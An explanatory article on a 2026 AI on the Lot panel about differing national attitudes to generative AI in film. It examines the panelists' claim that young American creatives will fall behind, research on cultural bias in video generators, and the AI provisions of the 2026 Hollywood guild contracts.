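# Hollywood's and foreign studios' attitudes to AI: the debate at AI on the Lot 2026

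## The conference and the panel

AI on the Lot is a yearly conference in Culver City, California, on the use of generative AI in film, television and other media. Generative AI is software trained on large collections of images, video, sound or text to produce new material of these kinds from a prompt or other input. At the fourth conference, on 27 and 28 May 2026, one panel discussed how attitudes to AI differ around the world. The panelists said that other countries had embraced it more readily than Hollywood, the American film and television industry. Roger Cheng, the journalist who moderated, warned in his write-up that if this difference lasts, the next generation of American creatives may be less competitive abroad.

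AI is a sensitive subject in Hollywood, where actors, writers and directors belong to unions known as guilds (SAG-AFTRA, the WGA and the DGA). The guilds' contracts limit how studios may use AI, and many of their members fear for their jobs. A claim that caution about AI will itself lead to job losses among young people directly challenges the guilds' position.

### AI on the Lot

The conference first met in May 2023, two weeks after the writers went on strike, when AI was already a contentious issue in the dispute. Its founders, Mike Gioia, Ian Eck and Todd Terrazas, wanted to bring together the filmmakers, visual-effects artists, technology companies and MIT researchers who worked with AI, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Gioia recalled that these groups had never talked to each other. The name refers to the studio lot, the grounds where a studio shoots its films,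 because the founders wanted the event to feel like part of the film business rather than an import from Silicon Valley.

Six hundred people came that first year, and the tickets sold out. Studio executives sat in the audience and took notes while independent filmmakers showed their experiments. The second conference, in 2024, drew 850 people, including representatives of at least 100 studios, but the studios still would not speak about AI in public. That changed in 2025, according to TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* (2025), when three executives and scientists from Amazon MGM Studios explained on stage how the company was bringing generative AI into its productions. Terrazas called it the first panel by a major studio on a "very taboo topic". A year later Amazon MGM Studios hosted the conference, partly on its lot and partly at the nearby Culver Theater.

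*Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference* (Kay, 2026) reports that attendance nearly doubled, from 1,256 in 2025 to 2,460 in 2026, according to the organisers. The 2026 figure is about four times that of 2023. These numbers only loosely measure Hollywood's interest, since AI on the Lot lists startup founders, developers and investors among the people visitors will meet. The increase could mean that more filmmakers use AI, or that more companies want to sell it to them.

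The organisers are open about wanting the technology to succeed. Terrazas is executive director of AI LA, the nonprofit behind the conference, and AI on the Lot (2025) names the companies Late Arrivals and FBRC.ai, the latter itself an AI studio, as producers of its events. In Curious Refuge's event listing, *AI on the Lot 2026*, the organisers say their most important measure of success is the connections made there, and they credit the conference with the start of dozens of AI studios and startups. When Culver City's council voted on 9 March 2026 to back the event, Gioia told CGTN that "it's all about legitimizing AI" and drawing AI film studios to the city.

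Some people at the 2026 conference did voice doubts about AI. Kay reports that the producer Lori McCreary called for industry standards and for contracts that spell out whether and how a writer has used AI, and that job losses came up regularly. Still, most of the speakers Kay quotes had a company or a film to promote, and AI on the Lot is best understood as a trade gathering. Terrazas later blamed the nervousness of 2023 on "a lack of education", and a 2026 panelist said much the same about American students.

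### The moderator and the panelists

Cheng is a reporter with no AI product to sell. His staff page, TheWrap's *Roger Cheng*, lists him as managing editor for business coverage and the site's subscription service. He moved to entertainment journalism in 2025, after nearly 25 years covering technology at CNET and *The Wall Street Journal*.

Richard Chuang had the longest career in film of anyone on the stage. He is usually counted as a co-founder of Pacific Data Images (PDI), one of the first computer-animation companies, with Carl Rosendahl, who started it in 1980, and Glenn Entis. Chuang joined in 1981 and Entis in 1982. Cheng's *Hollywood’s AI Aversion Could Have Consequences for the Next Generation*, the fuller of two accounts of the panel, says that PDI "later became Dreamworks", but DreamWorks was a separate company that bought PDI in two stages. It took a 40 per cent share in the 1990s,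 when the two companies agreed to make the film *Antz*, and bought the rest in 2000. Rosendahl also gives that date in *Carl Rosendahl*, a short profile for the Visual Effects Society. PDI then became PDI/DreamWorks, a unit of the studio, and worked on *Shrek* and its sequels until DreamWorks closed it in 2015.

The correction does not lessen Chuang's standing. ACM SIGGRAPH's *Richard Chuang*, a biography from the main professional society for computer graphics, credits him with writing PDI's first renderer (the program that turns the description of a scene into a finished picture) and supervising the visual effects of 16 live-action films. PDI's animation system won a technical award from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences in 1998. Chuang left the company in 2008. UC Davis, where he studied engineering, gives his time at PDI as 27 years. He had seen computers go from a curiosity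 in animation to the standard way to make it, and he was the panelist who spoke about the United States.

Stephan Vladimir Bugaj spoke for India, though he had joined JioStar, one of the country's largest media groups, only in early 2026, as its first senior vice-president for generative AI content and technology. C21Media's *Indian entertainment giant JioStar names its first senior VP for generative AI* lists earlier posts at the animation studio Pixar, the games company Telltale, the robot maker Hanson Robotics and Genvid Entertainment, where he was chief creative officer and helped to develop a format that mixes streaming, gaming and live audience participation. JioStar owns JioHotstar, a streaming service with more than 300 million users. Collective Media Network, a Mumbai company, produced *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, the AI-made series that Bugaj held up as India's achievement. It premiered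 on JioHotstar in October 2025, before he joined JioStar.

Mrinalini Rao leads research on international markets and growth at Google. She studies users in other countries, which explains why she was the panelist with examples from South Korea. Google also makes Veo, a well-known video generator, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, supplied the models for a short film whose director discussed it at the same conference.

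The fourth panelist, Christian Schussler (Schüssler in Norwegian sources), is chief executive of Reimagine Studios, an AI studio in Norway. Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *AI short film in 48 hours Odradenk* describes a workshop he ran with a Reimagine colleague in October 2024, where four teams of Norwegian filmmakers and technologists, 12 people in all, each made a short film entirely with AI in 48 hours. The films premiered that November at an AI conference in Oslo for more than 200 film professionals. Schussler helped initiate the conference and, according to Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *Nordic talents shaped the AI future in Oslo*, said there that the Nordic film industry must take an active part in developing AI. He told the panel in Culver City that he was working with the Norwegian government to train his models on the national library's holdings.

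Bugaj, Rao and Schussler all work for companies that make or use generative AI. Chuang's present interest is less clear, because SIGGRAPH Asia's *Richard Chuang*, which marks a lifetime award he received in 2025, names him as the founder of a company called d1n0 but doesn't describe its business. He has, however, spent his whole career bringing new digital tools into film production. Nobody on the panel represented a guild or a traditional Hollywood studio, although Amazon MGM Studios hosted the conference and both Chuang and Bugaj had once worked inside the studio system.

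What the speakers said may still be true. People who work with a tool every day know things about it that its critics do not, and Bugaj and Schussler could speak about India and Norway from inside companies there. But a writer whose contract restricts AI, or a studio lawyer worried about copyright, could have answered the charge of aversion, and neither was on stage. The panel also lacked studios from China and South Korea, though Bugaj brought up China and Rao brought up South Korea.

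### AI-generated, AI-assisted, and what counts as adoption

Much of the disagreement about who is ahead depends on which kinds of production are counted. *Mahabharat* is a fully AI-generated series. People wrote, directed and edited it, but generative AI made the pictures, with no filming or hand animation. Most of the productions that Hollywood companies showed at the same conference were AI-assisted or hybrid, meaning that human actors or artists do the work and AI makes or alters some elements.

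Two examples from TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, Cheng's second article on the conference, show the range of AI use. For *The Old Stories: Moses*, a biblical series with Ben Kingsley, actors performed in front of very large screens while AI produced the scenery behind them almost in real time. Earlier shows shot on such stages needed months to prepare their backgrounds. For the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, had her team animate the full film and then use a Google DeepMind model, trained on a style she had chosen, to enhance the images. She thought this probably cost more than ordinary animation would have.

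Bugaj compared his company's series with *Moses*, which people at the conference were calling Hollywood's first AI hybrid, and pointed out that India had already produced a fully AI-generated series in 2025. The comparison is fair for fully AI-generated series but reveals little about AI-assisted work, where the boundary is much harder to see. McCreary told another panel that asking writers whether they have used AI is no longer the right question, because so much of the software they rely on has it built in. By a broad enough definition, almost every studio in the world uses AI, which narrows the gap between countries.

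A second distinction is between attitude, meaning what people say or feel about AI, and adoption, meaning what studios and artists do with it. Cheng describes his panel's subject as the differing attitudes around the world and their effect on adoption, which assumes that attitudes drive adoption. Sometimes they do, but the conference's own history shows that the two can differ widely. In 2024 a hundred studios sent people to learn about AI and none would discuss it publicly, and by 2026 TheWrap was reporting that studios were quietly working AI tools into their production. Anyone who judged Hollywood by its public statements in those years would have underestimated its use of the technology. The opposite mistake is possible abroad, where a government or a broadcaster may be loudly enthusiastic while working artists are not.

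The panelists also described the attitudes of different groups. Chuang talked about students and teachers, Bugaj about Indian viewers, and Rao about Korean pop fans. We can't tell directly from viewers' acceptance of AI whether animators in the same country want to work with it, and we can't tell from either group's attitude what schools there teach.

### What is known of the discussion

Everything public about what the panelists said comes from Cheng's two articles for subscribers, the first written in the week of the conference and the second a week later. No recording, transcript or programme entry for the panel has turned up. In AI LA's *AI on the Lot 2024* (2024), the event page for the second conference, the organisers told ticket buyers that they would record every session but not live-stream any. Kay, who covered the 2026 conference for the trade publication *Screen*, does not mention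 the panel.

Cheng therefore chose which remarks to report. Bugaj gets the most space, with quotations in both articles, though it is not always clear whether he was speaking on stage or to Cheng separately. Rao and Schussler are each quoted directly once. Cheng reports no disagreement among the four and no questions from the audience, though there may have been both. Cutting an hour's conversation to a few hundred words removes the qualifications first, so a panelist who hedged a claim on stage could easily look more certain in print.

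This matters most for the claim behind the first article's headline. Cheng writes, in his own words, that readier adoption abroad could affect how competitive the next generation of creatives will be, and he presents this as one of the panel's "key takeaways". The only panelist he reports as making the point is Chuang, whom he paraphrases as saying that misinformation about AI has made American students fearful and that this risks leaving them behind globally. Cheng quotes him directly on a narrower point, the failure of American educators to learn the technology and teach it properly. Bugaj, Rao and Schussler described what was happening in India, South Korea and Norway, but Cheng does not quote any of them on the prospects of young Americans.

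## The panelists' case that young American creatives will fall behind

Nobody in Cheng's account of the panel sets out the whole argument about young Americans. Its parts come from different speakers. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. AI will be central to how people make films, series and other media.
2. People become skilled with AI by starting early and having good teachers.
3. Other countries give their young people an early start and good teaching.
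4. The United States discourages both.
5. Young Americans will compete with young people from those countries for the same work and the same audiences.
6. Young American creatives will therefore compete at a disadvantage.

Cheng predicted that AI will be central to media. Bugaj came closest to defending that prediction when he said, as TheWrap reports, that "two whole industries" with two and a half billion audience members were already running outside North America. He meant India's and China's, and he put China's AI anime business alone at $20 billion. But 2.5 billion is close to the two countries' combined population, so it can only be the number of people these industries might reach, not the number who have watched something made with AI.

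As examples of good teaching abroad, Rao mentioned a South Korean government plan for an AI textbook, and Schussler credited Norway's strong schools with a more nuanced view of the technology. Neither example concerns film. Chuang described how Americans discourage AI and concluded that young American creatives will fall behind.

The panelists' conclusion follows only if an early start makes people better with AI and young Americans and young foreigners will compete for the same work. In Cheng's account, no panelist states either assumption. The assumption about competition is easy to accept, since streaming services sell the same series in many countries and American studios already send effects work abroad. The assumption about an early start is much less obvious, and the argument depends mainly on it.

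Chuang's own career may be the best evidence for this argument. He joined PDI in 1981, when there was hardly any computer animation business, and PDI was one of the few companies that could make computer-animated features when the studios began to want them. If generative AI develops in the same way, a student who refuses to use it at 18 could find at 30 that people who started earlier hold the senior jobs and have set the working methods.

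Generative AI, however, is far easier to learn than computer graphics was in 1981. Mohd Hisham Saleh, a Malaysian writer and director, began the AI production of his short film *Jiwa Korup* in early 2025 and says in WILDsound's *JIWA KORUP film, reactions LGBTQ+ Festival (interview)* that the whole film took only 20 days. He had written the screenplay years before, and his page on the festival submission site FilmFreeway, *PARUT*, says he has more than 21 years of storytelling experience. Connie He had worked at Pixar before she made *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Both spent years learning to tell stories and took up AI late. A young American who learns to write, draw or edit first and turns to AI at 25 might lose very little by waiting. The panelists' argument holds only if starting early gives a lasting advantage, and Cheng reports no evidence from the panel that it does.

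### Chuang's petition and his remedy

Chuang's only evidence that Americans discourage AI was a story. He said students at a school in Northern California had signed a petition to ban it. Cheng doesn't give the school's name or level, the number of signatures, or what the ban would have covered. A petition against AI images in art classes would be much closer to the panel's concern than one against chatbots in essay writing, which would have little to do with film.

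Chuang thought that misinformation had made the students afraid of AI. "I blame a lot of educators for not educating them properly," he said, adding that American educators knew less about AI than they should. On this view, teachers who have never learned the tools can't correct what students hear elsewhere, so students avoid AI out of fear and leave school without a skill that their competitors abroad have.

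This would be easier to judge if Cheng had reported an example of the misinformation. Students certainly hear false things about AI, but a student is not misinformed if she opposes it because it might remove entry-level animation jobs, or because companies trained their models on artists' work without asking. Lessons on how the tools work might not change her mind.

People can also oppose AI and still use it. Six months after the panel, Cheng (2026) reported in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* that younger audiences had embraced using AI, though many still opposed it in entertainment and media. If the students who signed the petition resemble them, some may already be practised with AI. That weakens the claim that disapproval leaves young people without the skill, although using a chatbot for homework is poor preparation for making a film.

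Chuang's solution was for universities to hold AI classes for their professors. He wanted them to learn the technology's limits and guardrails (the restrictions on what it will produce), and how to use it to their benefit "rather than running away from it". This is sensible even for someone who rejects his view of the problem, because a professor who knows what a video generator does badly can help students decide when not to use one. But the classes would help students only once they reached university. If the petition came from a high school, those students would need better-informed teachers sooner.

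### Small budgets and small audiences

The panelists also said that because AI can cut the time and money a production takes, creatives could make shows and films for narrow interests that were once too expensive to serve. Bugaj's example was furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) who love *Star Trek*. Nobody could make a $100 million feature for them, he said, but there are thousands of such devoted audiences, and they "will pay for experiences that are in their niche".

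A made-up example shows why the budget matters so much. Suppose that the makers of a film keep $5 from each paying viewer after the cinema or streaming service has taken its share. The number of viewers they need to break even is then

viewers needed = total cost ÷ $5.

At $5 per viewer, a $100 million film needs 20 million paying viewers to break even, a $1 million film needs 200,000, and a $50,000 film needs 10,000. If a fandom has 300,000 members and one in ten pays, it brings in $150,000. A $1 million film would then lose $850,000, while a $50,000 film would make a $100,000 profit.

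AI does less to reduce the cost of finding viewers. If the makers of the $50,000 film must also spend $100,000 on advertising, they need all 30,000 fans to break even. Bugaj's stress on devoted fans therefore matters, because people who already gather in the same forums and at the same conventions are cheaper to reach than an equal number of mildly interested people scattered around the world. The K-pop company in Rao's example, which was building an AI star with the help of its "super fans", was relying on the same kind of devotion.

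Some filmmakers already work on budgets at the low end of this example. Hisham made *Parut*, an 88-minute feature, in five months, mostly with generative AI, and FilmFreeway lists its budget as 30,000 ringgit, or roughly $7,000. *Dreams of Violets*, a 75-minute drama set in Tehran during the protests of January 2026, reportedly cost even less. *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from Fountain 0, the company behind the film, says it took two months and cost less than $2,000. That figure can hardly include wages, since paying the film's two makers $3,000 a month each would have added $12,000. Fountain 0 also has a reason to report a low figure, because its business is generating films with AI.

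AI doesn't always make a production this cheap, and it probably made Connie He's short film more expensive. Jon Erwin, whose company made *The Old Stories: Moses*, told the conference that his team prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one without leaving the studio. But according to TheWrap, he also said the series employed 600 people in Los Angeles. A small fandom couldn't pay for that, so the argument about niche audiences applies mainly to fully AI-generated work by very small teams.

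Bugaj's other example was a feature film that a Malaysian director had generated with AI and shown at festivals abroad. Bugaj had seen it the year before. The film dealt with LGBTQ+ issues and domestic violence, and Bugaj said the director would have been arrested if the local censors had reviewed it. Bugaj valued the film as a way for the director to speak "in his own language with people who look like his culture".

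Cheng doesn't name the film. The closest matches are both by Hisham, and neither fits. *Parut* is a feature that won prizes at festivals abroad, but Free Malaysia Today's *Local AI film ‘Parut’ garners international acclaim* (2026) describes a story about a burn survivor, her estranged stepfather and a riot at a Hindu temple, with no LGBTQ+ theme. *Jiwa Korup* includes a gay relationship, which Hisham called a sensitive theme in Malaysia, but it is only 15 minutes long. Bugaj may have conflated the two or seen a different film.

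He probably overstated the danger of arrest. In January 2024 a court in Kuala Lumpur charged two filmmakers with insulting religious feelings in *Mentega Terbang*, a drama about a Muslim girl who explores other religions. They were the first people in Malaysia to face a criminal charge over a film's content, according to Azmi's *Malaysian filmmakers could face 1 year in jail for insulting ‘religious feelings’*. A film with LGBTQ+ characters is more likely to be cut or banned than to get its makers arrested. BenarNews' *Malaysia’s new censorship guidelines restrict content even more, filmmakers say* reports that cuts and bans are both possible under the May 2024 rules.

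Filmmakers can also avoid the censors without AI. *Mentega Terbang* dates from 2021, before the present video generators existed, and it first appeared on the streaming service Viu. Malaysia's film censorship rules didn't cover online platforms, as Free Malaysia Today's *For Malaysian filmmakers, censorship stifles optimism after overseas glory* (2024) explains. Viu withdrew the film after protests, and the home ministry then banned it. But AI can reduce the number of people who have to take the risk, because a generated film needs no local actors, crew or locations. *Dreams of Violets* is a clearer example of AI's usefulness than the Malaysian film, because its director, Ash Koosha, lives in exile in London and could not safely film in Iran. In The Guardian Nigeria's *AI feature film on Iran’s protest movement makes festival history*, he says that conventional methods could not have produced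 it.

Cheap production opens the same small audiences to young Americans, who know American fandoms better than anyone abroad does. The economic argument therefore supports the panelists' warning only if young Americans refuse to use AI tools while others adopt them. Foreign creatives could then win over those audiences first.

### How image and video models depict other places

Cheng also says that AI models built by American companies were trained mostly on Western images, so creatives outside the West find it hard to generate, for example, convincing people from a particular region of India. He adds that Chinese models may lean towards Chinese imagery in the same way.

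The bias arises because a video generator learns which pictures tend to go with which words. No prompt specifies everything in a shot, so the model fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training material. If most weddings in that material had a white dress and a church, a prompt for a wedding will usually produce both. *CuRe* (2025), a test of image generators, attributes the bias to training data from the web, where America and Europe are heavily overrepresented.

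In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in video. They prompted three models for clips of life in ten countries, and a fourth AI model answered questions about the people, setting and behaviour in each one. The best generator, Alibaba's Wan 2.2, got 56.8 per cent of the details right. The models did best on settings, and none scored above 52.1 per cent on behaviour, where a typical mistake would be a handshake instead of a namaste. When the team removed the country's name from prompts for scenes specific to one culture, LTX-2's scores fell by an average of 11.9 points on Iranian scenes but only 1.6 points on Canadian ones, as one would expect if the model defaults to Western scenes.

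People from the countries concerned rated the leading commercial models somewhat higher. In *CultureVidBench*, Han, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven video generators on 12 countries and recruited three native raters for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three commercial models scored between 0.70 and 0.77 for showing the right object or custom, and the four open models, which anyone can download, scored between 0.36 and 0.49. No model scored above 0.43 for visible text, such as signs and banners. Several models gave a Malaysian home Christmas-style decorations for Hari Raya, the festival at the end of Ramadan. Most could generate Ethiopian dancers but not the rapid shoulder-shaking that distinguishes the eskista dance.

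Han and colleagues found the models weaker on Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria than on the United States. The comparison uses scores from Google's Gemini, which gave higher scores than the native raters did, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The evidence for the Indian problem is also good, though it comes from still images. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found that image generators exoticised people from Northeast India, for instance by dressing them in red far too often. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Karnataka and Punjab, as well as in Ghana and Nigeria, to collect thousands of harmful images for *Going PLACES*. Some of the images broke religious norms or ignored local customs.

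There is much less support for Cheng's remark about Chinese models. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with four Western and four Chinese image models, all released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the Chinese models also produced too many white faces, except Hunyuan, whose faces were about 90 per cent Asian. Prompts in Chinese didn't remove the bias, and for three of the four models they increased the share of white faces. The Chinese video model HunyuanVideo was among those that turned Hari Raya into Christmas. Chinese models seem to have much of the same Western bias, perhaps because they are trained on data from the same web.

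An AI judge gave Alibaba's Wan 2.2 the highest cultural score in nine of the ten countries that Rani and colleagues tested. However, the judge was another Alibaba model, and when 45 residents of nine of the countries ranked the clips, they preferred Google's Veo.

Local filmmakers can correct some of these errors. When Rani and colleagues described the people, setting and gestures in more detail, Wan's score for settings rose from 47.8 to 69.3 per cent. Someone who knows how a Malaysian house looks can write such a prompt and discard inaccurate clips. Hisham used nearly 20,000 prompts for the 15 minutes of *Jiwa Korup*, though the main difficulties he mentions are consistent movement, believable emotion and a live-action look. Bugaj's praise for the Malaysian film, with its familiar faces and settings, also suggests that local filmmakers can work around the bias. For now, the bias makes local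 work slower and more laborious, but not impossible.

If the models depict the United States better than they depict Malaysia or Ethiopia, American filmmakers currently have an advantage, because they need fewer attempts to get a believable scene. Better models for other countries would remove that advantage, and young Americans who hadn't learned the tools by then would never have used it.

### National models and Norway's library

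Rao told the panel that India was building a national model with local data and imagery. Cheng reports this in one sentence and doesn't say who is building the model, where the images come from, whether their owners have agreed, or when filmmakers could use it. Without those details, the model is only a stated plan, and readers can't judge its value.

Much will depend on when developers add Indian images to the training. They can add local material cheaply by fine-tuning, a short second round of training on chosen examples. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an image generator built on a small budget, describes trying to correct the model's cultural bias this way, but the model still defaulted to Western patterns. Its developers concluded that cultural diversity has to come in during pre-training, the first and much larger round. If this one team's finding holds for other models, India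 would gain little by adding Indian pictures to a finished foreign model. It would also need pictures from every region, or the model could repeat the errors about the Northeast.

Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian artist known for his AI art, was not on the panel, but he made a similar proposal in an earlier interview that Cheng includes. Afegbua had met the same bias in Midjourney, a popular image generator, and spoke of building an African model from data, imagery and stories supplied by people on the continent. Cheng calls it a large language model, which ordinarily works with text, although the plan clearly includes pictures. There are no details of funding, partners or a date in Cheng's account. A single model for Africa would also have to represent dozens of countries, and Nigerian images would not help it depict the eskista.

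Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study in which people judged how image generators depicted their own cultures, suggested the simpler step of having models offer a range of pictures from different cultures. That would make the Western default less dominant, but it wouldn't help if the model has never learned what the dance looks like.

Norway has produced the most, although nearly all of it is the National Library's work rather than Schussler's. He told the panel that everything published in Norway enters the library, whose holdings go back hundreds of years. He hoped that training his models on those holdings would "help safeguard the culture" as AI makes everything more alike. *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, confirms that the law requires the library to collect and preserve published material.

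The library's own work on AI has mostly concerned language. In 2024 the government had it study, with NTNU and the University of Oslo, how much copyrighted material improves Norwegian language models (National Library of Norway, *The Mímir Project*, 2024). According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*, models trained with copyrighted Norwegian newspapers and books were better than those trained without them, and the project was meant to provide evidence for possible agreements between the state and the rightsholders. In 2025 the library took on the new role of providing language models in Norwegian and in minority languages such as Sami, free for anyone to use without limit (Brygfjeld, 2025, presentation).

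A later agreement with rightsholders lets the library train language models on text from copyrighted press publications and share the models with the public, according to *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) from Kopinor, which licenses copying for Norwegian authors and publishers. The agreement provides payment to the rightsholders and excludes some publications and articles. Norway also has a family of open language models called Borealis. *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*, from Sigma2, which runs the country's supercomputers, concedes that the Norwegian models can't match the largest foreign ones in size but argues that a model refined for a single field can outperform a far larger one in that field.

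Little of this helps a film studio directly. The agreement covers text and the library's own training, so it gives Schussler's company no right to train a video generator on copyrighted films or photographs. The library also makes image models, but information labs' *Humans of AI* says the lab mainly aims to improve access to the collections with tools that read handwriting, transcribe speech and catalogue documents. Schussler would need separate permission for recent pictures and films. He could use works that are out of copyright, but film has existed only since the 1890s, and most of what the library holds from earlier centuries must be print. Cheng does not report a signed agreement, a choice of data or a finished model.

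Even a complete success would not shut young Americans out, because the library intends its models for everyone. A filmmaker in Los Angeles can download an open Norwegian model as easily as a filmmaker in Oslo can, though she may not notice its errors about Norway.

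## Hollywood's reasons for caution, and how much AI it already uses

The panelists called Hollywood averse to AI the same spring its guilds were negotiating new four-year contracts with the studios. Writers ratified theirs in April 2026, actors reached a tentative deal in early May, and directors followed in June. None of these contracts bans generative AI outright, but they all attach conditions to it, which are a better guide to what people in Hollywood object to than the word "aversion".

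### The case for caution

The most basic complaint is about consent. Loryn Brantz created the Good Advice Cupcake, a cartoon character, while she worked at BuzzFeed. In May 2026, Amazon announced a BuzzFeed series about the character that would be made with generative AI. Brantz condemned BuzzFeed for "taking my character and giving it to an AI platform" (Gizmodo, 2026). She alleged that the company had repeatedly assured her it would not use the character without her input, though she had no legal means to enforce this. Artists who work for companies were losing control of their characters long before AI, but a company can now continue an artist's work with far fewer people who can draw like her, so it has less reason to ask for her consent.

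The objection to training on copyrighted work extends this complaint to every artist whose work was used. In *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision*, Tangermann quotes the voice actor Billy West, who said that AI contains "the collective works of millions of artists and wordsmiths" and that an artist who uses it becomes "a grave robber of sorts". The complaint holds even if courts find the use lawful, because artists can still end up competing with a product made from their own work. Studios also face a legal risk if a generator copies somebody else's character. According to Kay, Nik Kleverov, who is directing the AI-animation hybrid *Critterz*, told the conference that his company logs every prompt to make sure none refers to an established title.

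A writer who is paid and asked for permission could still think that AI spoils the work. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) reports that at the Cannes film festival in May, the actor and writer Seth Rogen said of people who would rather use AI than go through the process of writing, "you shouldn't be a writer. Because you're not writing." If Rogen is right, students who start with AI may learn less about writing than students who avoid it, the opposite of what the panel warned. Some people who have adopted AI partly agree. Ryan Kavanaugh, whose company makes films with AI, told AI on the Lot that filmmakers need real production experience to get the most out of the technology.

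Jobs are another reason for caution. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) describes worries among camera operators, designers and other crew members that studios will use AI to replace them rather than help them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiates for SAG-AFTRA, acknowledges the same fear among working-class actors. This directly counters Chuang's point, because skill with AI is worth little to a young American if studios use AI instead of hiring beginners.

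Studios could also lose viewers and prestige. Cheng later reported that many younger Americans oppose AI in entertainment even though they use it. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences now considers acting for an Oscar only if humans demonstrably performed it.

The way the two sides bargain strengthens these objections. Studios dislike writing contract terms for a technology they don't yet use regularly, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* attributes the 2023 breakdown over AI, which led to a strike, to that reluctance. But once a use is routine, workers have much less power to change it. Those who expect this have good reason to resist early and loudly, even if they would accept AI on the right terms. Their resistance can easily look like fear of the technology to an outsider.

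### What studios owe actors

The actors' contract has the most detailed rules, which cover digital replicas, or computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin on the terms won in 2023, explains that a studio owns any replica it makes of an actor during a production but can't use it in another project without the actor's consent and, usually, further payment. A producer who wants to scan an actor must ask at least 48 hours ahead, or at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away, and can't put the request in small print. The producer must ask again for any use other than the one described when the actor consented.

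By 2026 these rules had gaps. Producers could build a replica from ordinary footage of a film without scanning anyone, for example, and the contract did not explicitly cover that. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, of which these matter most:

| What the producer does | Rule from 2023 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
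| Builds a replica from ordinary footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | All the protections for replicas apply |
| Alters a performance with a replica | Needs no new consent if the change stays within the script, performance or recording | Only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | Needs no consent | Needs consent, for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027 |
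| Uses a replica made elsewhere, such as one the actor owns | Needs consent, with pay open to negotiation | Must pay at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| Uses a replica during a strike | May do so if the actor consented before the strike | May not do so if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The dubbing rule matters most for competition abroad. A studio can use a copy of an American actor's voice to dub a production into Hindi or Korean, and it doesn't need the actor's permission if filming starts before July 2027. For productions that start filming later, the actor can refuse or demand more money. A foreign studio that has not signed the contract is not bound by this rule when it dubs its own actors.

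The contract treats "synthetics" separately. These are AI-generated figures that look like human performers but are not recognisable as any particular person and are not voiced by a human. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an "actress" that the production company Particle6 introduced in 2025. Before the talks, people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask that producers who used a synthetic pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios rejected this "Tilly tax" because they still considered such performers hypothetical.

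Instead, the studios agreed not to put a synthetic in a role that a human could play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must first notify the union and bargain with it. The producer also has to show that the synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned.

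The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so much will depend on how arbitrators interpret it. Crabtree-Ireland's examples are stunts that no human could perform and characters who are themselves artificial. He expects the procedure to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That seems plausible for a studio with a soundstage booked and a crew waiting, but less so for a fully AI-generated film, which has no shoot to delay.

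Members approved the deal with 91.4 per cent of the vote, but *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* puts turnout at 19.3 per cent, so fewer than 18 per cent of eligible members voted yes. The result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms.

### Writers, directors and the training of models

The writers' rules on credit date from 2023. Text that AI produces doesn't count as literary material or as source material, meaning an existing work, such as a novel, that a script draws on. A writer who adapts someone else's material can receive a lesser credit and less money, so a studio can't generate a draft, hire a writer to fix it and then credit her as if she had only adapted it. The studio must also tell her if material it gives her came from AI. She may use AI herself if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it.

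The 2026 contract keeps these protections and adds one on AI training. According to the guild's summary (WGA, 2026), a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Actors won a similar clause, and so did directors, as *DGA Responds to Slump by Limiting TV Actors From Taking Director Jobs* (2026) reports.

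None of this amounts to a veto or a guaranteed share. The guilds' contracts are weakest on AI training, which is also their broadest complaint. The actors' clause, as the talent agents summarise it, covers only paid licences to companies unaffiliated with the producer, and only for AI systems on public sale. On that wording, a licence from Amazon MGM Studios to Amazon's own cloud business would not trigger it. It also doesn't cover companies that train on films without a licence. The guilds also failed to win a share of revenue from public AI models. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, the studios argued that licensing to AI companies was not yet a real source of income. Disney had planned a licensing venture with OpenAI, but it collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

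Directors gained more control over the use of AI on a production. Their contract renews a 2023 provision that a person must perform a director's duties, so a studio can't delegate them to generative AI. While negotiating to hire a director, the studio must now disclose whether and how it will use AI. It must consult the director before using generative AI in a picture's creative elements, and the director controls any AI-generated footage. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarizes the principle as "footage is footage", meaning that directors have the same rights whether footage comes from a camera or a computer.

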